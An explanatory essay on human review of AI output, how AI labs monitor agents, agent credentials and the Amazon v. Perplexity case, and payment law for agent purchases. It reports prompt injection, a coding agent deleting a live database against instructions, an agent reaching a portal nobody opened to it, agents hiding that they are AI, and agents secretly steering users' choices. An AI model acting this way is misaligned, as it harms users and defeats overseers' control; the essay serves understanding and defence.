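*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms each on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very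 experienced ones.

The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its readers' trust. But reviewers might not do better with a more accurate product. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on limiting the material that institutions must review, cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

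Warnings don't reliably stop reviewers from accepting AI errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians, including experts, who followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

A small test with emergency doctors had a better result. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked on that note removed the false description, and the least experienced one left it in. One case is too few to estimate how often doctors catch such errors. Six other drafts omitted something, but the doctors omitted the same thing in 21 of 36 notes they wrote by hand.

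Reviewers can also let errors through for sound reasons. Bartolucci and Vivo consider a reviewer who glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and decides whether to check it properly. If the aim is to keep total costs low, the reviewer should check only drafts whose risk exceeds

θ / (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of the delay that review time causes to everything else in the queue, κ is how effectively review removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, and so the threshold. In their example, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would check a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong when the queue is short, but would pass it unread when the queue is long. The reviewer in this model is neither careless nor biased, so telling staff to be more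 careful would not change the outcome unless the firm also gave them more time or less work.

### Sampling

A firm that can't read everything can check a random sample and infer the quality of the rest. In the first example, the reviewer who clears 462 items a day decides about 23 escalated cases and checks about 44 of the others, which leaves about 395 that nobody reads.

Even if all 44 are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 6.6% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or around 26 errors among the unread items. If the samples contain no errors for 20 working days, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The samples can be combined this way only if the system and the kind of work have not changed, so the count has to start again when the supplier replaces the model. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half of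 them, the true limit is about twice as high.

Sampling therefore makes more sense after a period of full checking. Utah's arrangement for AI prescription renewals follows this order, reducing human review in phases.

### Letting AI review first

Another AI system can read everything first and pass whatever looks wrong to a person. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and that the checking system finds 16 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good drafts. The person then has 65 drafts to read, and the four bad drafts that the system missed go out with their errors. At 8 minutes each, reading the 65 drafts takes less than 9 hours, compared with almost 67 hours for reading all 1,000 at 4 minutes each.

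Many more errors get through if the two systems make the same mistakes, which is likely when one model writes the drafts and a similar one checks them. If the checker finds only eight of the 20 errors, the other 12 go out. The reviewer can't tell from their workload that anything is wrong, because they have slightly less to read than before. To find out, someone has to read a random sample of the drafts that the checker passed.

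### Sorting work by risk

Breast cancer screening offers the best evidence for spending less human time on low-risk cases. In a national programme, AI tagged some scans as normal, left others unclassified, and used a safety net to alert radiologists to suspicious scans they might have dismissed. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 on unclassified ones and 99 on those in the safety net. Reading times alone can't show whether the 16 seconds reflect well-placed confidence in the tag or the kind of deference that Dratsch and colleagues found.

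The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, which were 56.7% of the total. Doctors would still have detected 16.7% more cancers than in the group screened without AI, and would have recalled 15% fewer women for further tests. Radiologists had in fact read those scans, so the calculation doesn't show how they would behave if they saw only the difficult ones. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites large trials, including MASAI, as evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some kinds of screening with no meaningful loss of detection.

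Screening suits this approach because the same narrow question applies to every scan, and later tests show whether the answer was right. A law firm that wants to sort contracts by risk often won't learn for years which of the ones it rated low-risk contained a mistake. It can still sort them by how much harm a mistake would do, which it can usually judge from the contract's value and the client's circumstances.

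### Hiring reviewers or limiting the work

Adding reviewers may help only briefly if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates the reviewing load as the number of items times the minutes each needs, and asks when it will exceed the time available. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. Slowing the growth gains much more time.

A firm can reduce its review load by giving the AI system less to do. Institutions that must accept what the public sends them, such as American courts handling filings from self-represented litigants, have fewer options. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Naito proposes scoring each submission by features that software can count, such as pages, claims and cited references,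 and capping the total score that enters review at once. Submissions beyond the cap would wait. In his simulation, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone, but he chose the parameter ranges himself, and the advantage mostly disappears if the effect fades within about six years. People with good applications would also have to wait.

### When a signature no longer shows judgement

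Review gets gradually worse as reviewers have less time for each item. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average, even though an examiner had approved each one.

Dividing the time a person spent signing by the number of items shows whether they could have judged each one. Someone who signs 462 items in six hours has about 47 seconds for each, which isn't enough if a check takes four minutes. They can still vouch for the process if they chose the system, tested it, sampled its work and decided the escalated cases. A signature on that basis may be acceptable for routine letters, but it misleads a recipient who expects someone to have considered the particular item, as a judge expects of a brief.

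People at AI companies now look at a tiny part of what AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour and has tested both companies' monitoring tools. They infer from OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic's 2026 reports indicate that its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which people review about 50. The software flags one or two records in every thousand, so people see roughly one in a million or fewer.

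These figures describe reviews that look for dangerous or unauthorized behaviour. Engineers may also read the code that an agent wrote, so people may have seen some of the work these reviews didn't cover. Anthropic's figures also cover only its most-used internal platform. Even so, the figures show how much the two companies rely on software to choose what people see. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that clearing 5,000 flags from an incident at 50 a week would take about two years, although a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

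The paper also cites an Anthropic trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, someone who approves an agent's proposal may add little to it.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting errors. American airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the examiners already know. A law firm could put invented quotations into some of the drafts that go to a partner, and remove them before the drafts leave the office. People who suspect a test tend to be more careful, so the results would overstate how many errors they normally catch. According to the paper, no AI company has published such a test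 of its human reviewers. A reviewer who approves most of the planted errors is probably approving real ones too, and is still accountable for them.

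## Letting an AI agent use a person's or a company's credentials

Letting an AI agent log in as oneself is a form of delegation, which means giving another person or a system limited authority to act in one's name. The person approves work the agent hasn't done yet, unlike a reviewer who signs an existing draft, and the website or database may be unable to distinguish the agent from the person. The limits of that authority depend mostly on the credential, which can be a logged-in browser, a password, a token or the agent's own account.

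### Four ways in

When a person logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with every later request so that the person doesn't have to enter the password again. An agent that controls the browser works within that session. The site receives the usual cookie, often from the usual computer, and records a visit by the user. The agent can do whatever the user could do without logging in again. The user can stop the agent by turning it off or logging out, but the site offers no way to limit it to, for example, reading old orders.

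Some agents run the browser on a company's computers instead of the user's. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* describes Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. Each user gets a virtual machine, a software-based computer running on remote hardware. Meta says a background service on that machine holds the user's credentials and the agent handles only placeholders, which another component replaces with the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. No independent auditor had confirmed this by late September. Meta also tells users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

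A person can also give the agent a password. The agent, or the company that runs it, can then log in at any hour without the user. The site receives an ordinary login, perhaps from an unfamiliar place, and its log again names the user. A password usually gives access to the whole account. To revoke the agent's access, the user has to change the password, which locks out everyone else who relied on it and may not end a session that is already open. If the site also sends a code to the user's phone, the agent has to wait until the user passes the code on.

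A token is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password, and it can carry fewer permissions than the account has. Many online services issue such tokens through OAuth, a technical standard whose current main version dates from 2012. Suppose someone wants an agent to read their calendar:

1. The agent sends the user's browser to the calendar service, along with the agent's registered name and a list of the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes.
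2. The user logs in on the calendar service's own page, so the agent never receives the password.
3. The service displays the requested permissions, and the user agrees or refuses.
4. If the user agrees, the service sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
5. The agent exchanges the code for an access token and proves that it is the program that asked for it.
6. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the service checks that the token is still valid and covers the request.

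Access tokens often expire within hours, but the agent may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again. Its access can then last for months. The user can end that access in the calendar service's settings without changing their password. The service can record which user agreed and which program made the request.

OAuth has limits too. The service decides which scopes exist, and a single permission to send e-mail may cover both a reply to a colleague and a message to every customer. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. OAuth also works only where the service offers it, so a shop that doesn't want agents can decline to issue tokens.

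An agent can also have its own identity, such as an account that an administrator creates for it, with a cryptographic key that proves which program is calling. The administrator gives this account only the permissions the work requires and can disable it without affecting any employee. The agent's name then appears in the log, but a name like "invoice-agent-3" doesn't show who set the agent to work. A 2020 extension to OAuth addresses this with tokens that identify both the program and the person it is acting for.

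| Way in | What the system receives | What someone can limit | How to withdraw it | Whose act the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's logged-in browser | The user's session | Little, apart from steps that require a new login or a code | Turn off the agent or log out | The user's |
| A shared password | An ordinary login | Little | Change the password and end open sessions | The user's |
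| A token from OAuth | A token linked to the user and the agent | Permissions and duration | Cancel the token | The user's, through a named program |
| The agent's own identity | The agent's account and key | Permissions, duration, hours and systems | Disable the account | The agent's, and the person's if the token names both |

The last two methods need the system owner's cooperation. The first two need only the user's, so an owner who objects has to find the agent, block it or go to court.

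### *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

The main American law that website owners have tried to use is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking statute. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, and allows private lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, an owner who sues has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

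Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered users a reward for recruiting friends, and its software sent invitations to their Facebook friends through Facebook's systems. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, held that Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its cease-and-desist letter. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have believed that its users' permission was enough. The court also said that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act. It compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe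 deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank. Once the bank throws him out and bans him, he needs the bank's consent as well as his friend's to come back and open the box.

A user who lends an AI agent a logged-in account resembles the friend with the key, and the website's owner resembles the bank.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity says in its brief that the Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself and needs the user's additional approval to make a purchase.

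Amazon first complained to Perplexity in August 2025, tried to block its Comet browser and sent a cease-and-desist letter. On 4 November 2025, it sued in federal court in California under the CFAA and the state's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome while its agent entered private accounts and made purchases. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing AI product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

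On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* in granting Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case is pending. Courthouse News reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

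The comparison to a key came up again when three judges heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Perplexity preferred to compare the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers direct how the Assistant moves around the site, which isn't needed to fill in an address.

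The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court found that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, not Perplexity. It also found that Perplexity does not use the Assistant as a tool to get in. The user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and returning instructions do not by themselves amount to access. Nor could the Assistant itself be the one accessing the site, because the statute covers access by a person. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

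The court also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon's site unlawfully, its customers could face criminal liability for helping it do so. Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The state law defines access more broadly, but it too focuses on the person who accesses the site or causes the access.

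*Power Ventures* remains good law, but the court distinguished it. As Cooley explains, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine, while everything Comet does on Amazon passes through the user's computer. On that reasoning, Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's computers and so needed no authorization. The court therefore did not decide whether Amazon's letter had withdrawn Perplexity's authorization.

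This distinction is easy to apply, but it depends on engineering choices that users rarely notice. A shopper who asks for a cheap kettle doesn't care whether the browser runs on their laptop or in a data centre, and either way the maker's model may choose every click. The best reason for the ruling is the risk to users, since the Act is a criminal statute whose drafters did not have such tools in mind. The ruling's weakness is that the company with the most control over the agent escapes liability, while the user, who may not have watched any of the steps, is treated as the person who acted.

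On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger panel to rehear the case (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, and no judge asked for a vote.

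Amazon amended its complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted and relying more on contract law than hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on how Comet's messages travel, a version that works differently could lead to a different result.

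### What website owners can still do

The August ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges estimated Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far and did not decide the case. They expressly left open whether Perplexity, on other facts, might "exercise control over the Assistant in such a way as to gain entry". Agents that run in the cloud are the obvious candidates for such a finding. Muse, for example, browses from a virtual machine that Meta provides, so its requests do not pass through the shopper's own computer. A court could still decide that the shopper is the one using that machine, but Cooley advises developers that agents of this kind carry more risk.

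Contract law is the most direct alternative, though it applies more easily to the customer than to the agent's maker. Amazon's Conditions of Use bind its account holders, and Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity is not a party to them. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms with users. Amazon could presumably close the account of a shopper who keeps using an agent, though suing its own customers would be less attractive.

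In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries about those customers. If websites can make any visit a breach of contract, people may become liable because they didn't check the terms of every service they use. But Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these visits, and a website needs some legal way to keep out hostile software. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets, and asks whether Amazon might similarly succeed on other legal theories. Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels (interference with someone else's property, here a server), interference with a contract, and the federal law against circumventing technical protections.

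State law is also unsettled. A federal court's interpretation of the California statute does not bind California courts, and other states have their own computer-crime laws, which the Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider. Federal appeals courts in other circuits may also read the CFAA differently.

The decision does not require websites to allow agents. On the evening of 20 September, people who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a page with the message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping people on its own pages, where it sells advertising,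 and it runs its own shopping agents. It says that one of them, Buy for Me, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

Amazon could not have kept Muse out with robots.txt, a file that websites publish to tell named programs which pages to avoid. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's file disallowed 99 programs entirely, but Muse has no published name to list, and a program can ignore the file anyway. Amazon has not explained how it recognized Muse, so other sites can't copy its method. Engineers are developing a standard under which an agent would sign its requests cryptographically so that a site could verify whose agent it is. This would help sites that want to admit some agents, but operators who expect their agents to be refused have no reason to use it.

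When users lend an agent their browser, its maker may also see what they do there. The Comet Assistant sends Perplexity screenshots, which can include whatever the account page displays. In a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, two Californians allege that Comet also sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history and without them opening the Assistant. No court or independent technical investigation has confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

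### Credentials that belong to one person

A shopper who lets an agent use their logged-in Amazon session mostly risks their own money and account. Some credentials also work as signatures, and rules forbid or restrict sharing them.

In the US federal courts, lawyers file documents online through personal accounts. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing counts as a person's signature if it comes through that person's account, they authorized it and their name is in the signature block. The duties under Rule 11 attach to that signature. An agent with a lawyer's login could therefore produce a signed court document by filing it, provided that the lawyer had authorized the filing. If the lawyer hadn't, they could argue that the signature wasn't theirs, but they would still have to explain why software had unrestricted access to their account. People without lawyers can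 usually file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it.

Many lawyers have assistants file documents for them, and the electronic filing rules of some federal districts allow this by limiting password use to the account holder and an "authorized agent". Those rules were written with secretaries and paralegals in mind, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers software. A cautious firm can let an AI system assemble the documents and fill in the form, and have a person read the final version and submit it.

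The US Patent and Trademark Office's April 2024 guidance on AI tools allows people to use AI to prepare documents and fill in forms, but only natural persons can have user accounts. A patent lawyer can sponsor a paralegal for an account as support staff, but not an AI system. An agent therefore cannot have its own identity in the filing system, although that would leave the clearest record of what it did. The person who signs a submission must also enter the signature personally.

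The strictest rules cover electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids and many stimulants. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) requires a prescriber to sign each one with two of three factors: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a device that generates codes), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Any such device must be separate from the computer they are using. Completing this procedure counts as the legal signature. Staff may enter the prescription details, but only the prescriber may sign.

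The DEA's rules also require prescribers to keep sole possession of the device and not to share the password or other secret with anyone. Prescribers have one business day to report a lost, stolen or compromised device. A doctor who lets even a trusted nurse sign violates these rules, so it makes no difference whether an AI system counts as staff. The separate device also helps enforce the rule, because an agent that controls only the doctor's computer can't touch the device or supply a fingerprint. The blood-pressure drug from the first section is usually not a controlled substance, so a clinic has more choice in how an agent helps with its renewal.

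### Agents with an employee's permissions

Companies often connect an agent to an employee's existing account because it takes only a few minutes, and the agent can then open everything the employee can. People collect permissions as they change jobs within a company, and few use them all. When someone asks the agent a question, it may search every folder it can reach, including some that a colleague would have considered off limits.

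Prompt injection makes broad permissions more dangerous. An attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, document or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no credential because the agent already has one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, all together. An agent that reads an employee's inbox and can also reply has all three. Agents have also reached systems that nobody opened to them, as with an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, so a company needs other protections besides limits on the credential.

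An agent can do damage even when no one is attacking it. In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, but an account that couldn't change the live database would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent did.

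The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has required "least privilege" in its catalogue of security controls for federal systems since long before AI agents existed. This means giving users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access that their tasks need. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. It proposes a project with companies to work out how existing standards, including OAuth, could be used to identify agents, limit what they may do, link their actions to people and record those actions. The paper asks for comments and imposes no requirements.

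South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest that an agent carry one credential that identifies its user, another that describes the agent, and a third in which the user delegates particular powers to it. A service could check all three before acting. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, recommends in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents act visibly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. Both proposals work only if services recognize the new credentials, and website owners with reasons to refuse agents may be slow to do so.

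Evidence about current practice is thin. Companies that sell identity software published or paid for many of the surveys on agents' credentials, and they benefit from alarming results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers at several universities, is more independent, but it covers products and not the companies that use them. It reviews the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Most did not disclose by default that they were AI, and only seven published a stable name and range of internet addresses by which a website could verify them. The true number that can be verified this way may be somewhat higher, because documentation can be incomplete. An office that buys one of the other agents may be unable to tell the agent's visits from its employees' in an outside company's records.

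### Choosing the access

A clinic that wants an agent to help with prescription renewals could make the following decisions in order, because each one limits the ones after it.

1. **Whose identity.** If the records software allows it, the agent gets its own account. Borrowing a person's session is reasonable for small personal tasks, such as comparing prices while the user watches, if the site's terms allow it.
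2. **Scope.** The agent may read the medicine list and recent readings of patients who have asked for a renewal, and may write drafts. It can't open other patients' records or send anything to a pharmacy.
3. **Duration.** Its access expires at the end of the working day, and the clinic's administrator can cancel it sooner. Access for a single project ends with the project.
4. **Approval points.** The prescriber reads each draft and sends it. In other work, a person approves whatever reaches outsiders, is hard to undo or commits money. The agent must not be able to click the approval button itself, so the approval belongs in a login or device that it doesn't control.
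5. **Logs.** For each action, the clinic records the agent, the person it was working for, what it read or changed, and who approved the result. It keeps these records where the agent can't edit them.

If the software has no separate accounts for agents, the clinic can still export the requests, let the agent draft replies in a file, and have an employee copy the approved ones back. This is slower, but the agent never holds a credential. The clinic also has to check that its contract with the agent's maker allows patient information to be sent outside the clinic.

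Some signs that an agent was given access in a bad way appear early. Someone has pasted a password into a chat or a settings file. The setup guide asks an employee to turn off two-factor login or forward the codes. The agent works only when it passes as a human user on the website. The log shows an employee updating records at three in the morning, and nobody can tell whether she or the agent did it. A company can also check by cancelling the agent's access. If an employee can no longer log in, the agent was using that employee's credentials.

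## Letting an AI agent pay and make contracts

An AI agent that can log in to an online shop can often buy things there too, if the shop allows agents. A purchase creates a contract between the user and the seller and takes money from the user's account. Contract law determines whether the user has to accept the purchase, and payment law determines whether the bank has to return the money. A refund from the bank does not by itself cancel the contract.

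### Contracts that software makes

In the United States, software could bind its user to contracts long before anyone sold AI agents. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers much of the same ground nationwide. The model law's drafters were thinking of companies whose computers ordered stock from one another. They defined an "electronic agent" as software that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Their official comments treat it as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

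Under the version of Section 14 in force in Massachusetts, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A person can also form a contract with a program, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete an order. The drafters thought the intention to make a contract comes from the people who program and use the machine, so they rejected the objection that a machine cannot have that intention.

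Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comments, this includes what the person's software does, so a purchase order is attributable to the buyer whether the buyer types it, an employee types it with the buyer's permission, or the buyer's computer sends it when stock runs low. The seller may prove that the order was the buyer's act in any way, including by showing that a security procedure such as a password or cryptographic key worked. The supposed buyer can still rebut that evidence by showing that a hacker sent the order.

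Section 10 deals with errors. Suppose someone orders 1,000 items from a website when they meant to order 100. If the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, they may cancel, provided they tell the seller promptly, return the goods or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and have not benefited from the goods. The seller cannot remove this right by contract, so it has a reason to show a confirmation page before the order goes through.

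### Terms that nobody chose

These rules suit a program that reorders stock, because its owner has set the supplier, the quantity and the highest price. Someone who asks an AI agent for a cheap hotel near the station leaves the agent to choose the hotel, the room and the cancellation terms. The agent's developer has never heard of the hotel, and the user hasn't seen the terms. A court would still probably hold the user to an ordinary booking of the kind they asked for, since they started the agent for that purpose. It is harder to predict what a court would do if the agent also signed them up for a year's membership to get a discount.

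The Act's drafters assumed that an electronic agent works within preset programming, but wrote that software able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" might appear during the Act's useful life. They left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

One option is to apply the law on human agents to software. An employer whose assistant goes out for stamps and buys a car generally doesn't have to pay for the car, unless the employer approved the purchase or gave the dealer reason to think they had. The same rule would protect users from purchases far outside their request. But the user chose the tool, and the seller usually can't see what the user asked for. Sellers would also have good reason to refuse to deal with agents if users could easily disown what the agents bought.

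Section 10 offers users little help when their own program makes a mistake, because its right to cancel covers only a person's error in dealing with someone else's program. The user's program has also probably clicked through the confirmation page meant for a person. The general law of mistake still applies, but one side's mistake rarely undoes a contract unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcement would be unconscionable. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives an example that might qualify, in which an agent buys a product that the retailer mistakenly listed at an absurdly high price.

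### Authorized and unauthorized payments

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect American consumers who use debit cards and bank transfers. The regulation limits what a consumer can lose through unauthorized transfers and requires banks to investigate reported errors, as American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready* explains. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing can lose at most $50, and someone who reports it later can lose up to $500. Someone who does not report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can lose everything a thief takes after the 60 days.

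Giving an agent access to an account weakens the consumer's protection against unauthorized transfers. If a consumer gives someone a card, password or code, Regulation E does not treat that person's transfers as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that such a transfer is authorized even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

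Regulation E leaves open whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes. The transfer may count as authorized either way. If the agent or the company running it counts as a person, the consumer gave that person access. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant under a different statute, the consumer made the transfer personally. A transfer remains unauthorized, however, if someone obtained the password by fraud or robbery. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because an attacker's hidden text causes the payment but the agent makes it with access that the consumer gave freely.

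Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, which reprints the Goodwin article, a payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But cardholders may also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, which makes a credit card the safer choice for an agent's purchases. Companies get less protection than consumers. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a company generally has to honour a transfer that passed the security procedure it agreed with its bank, if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

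Lawyers disagree about how much liability banks face. Goodwin considers it largely settled that users lose disputes with their banks, and expects the main risk to come from disputes with the platform that initiates the payment. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up bearing the cost of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also lists an "incorrect" transfer as an error that a bank may have to correct. Goodwin's reading seems stronger when an agent orders the wrong thing, because a bank that sends the requested amount to the requested shop has not made an incorrect transfer.

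The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces Regulation E and could settle the matter, but Chargeflow found no rule or guidance from it on AI agents as of November 2026. The Center for Data Innovation wants the Bureau to update the regulation so that consumers can contest an agent's wrong orders. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would pay for some of the resulting refunds, also says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to payments made by agents.

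### Paying while the payer is absent

EU law requires "strong customer authentication" when someone starts an electronic payment or accesses a payment account online (European Banking Authority, 2022). The payer must supply two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from their phone. For an online purchase, the authentication must also be specific to the amount and the recipient. The United Kingdom kept the requirement after leaving the EU, and Freshfields (2026) lists it among the regulatory concerns for payments by AI agents.

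An agent that shops while its user watches can stop at this step and let the user approve the payment. The rules are poorly suited to purchases made while the user is asleep and can't approve them. Low-value payments, payments to recipients on the payer's trusted list and transactions that the payment provider rates as low-risk can be exempt. For subscriptions, the customer authenticates once, when agreeing to the subscription, and the merchant then charges the card without the customer present. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to PSD2 Questionnaire Interview* (2022) reports growing use of these merchant-initiated transactions, which fall outside the authentication requirement.

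An agent's purchase may look like a merchant-initiated transaction, but Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, conclude that the two are not equivalent. The recipient of the money starts a merchant-initiated transaction, whereas an agent starts a payment for the payer. They add that some arrangements in which an agent pays directly from a bank account may count as payment initiation, a service that requires a licence as well as strong customer authentication. A user could authenticate a spending limit in advance, but nobody would yet know the exact amount or the recipient.

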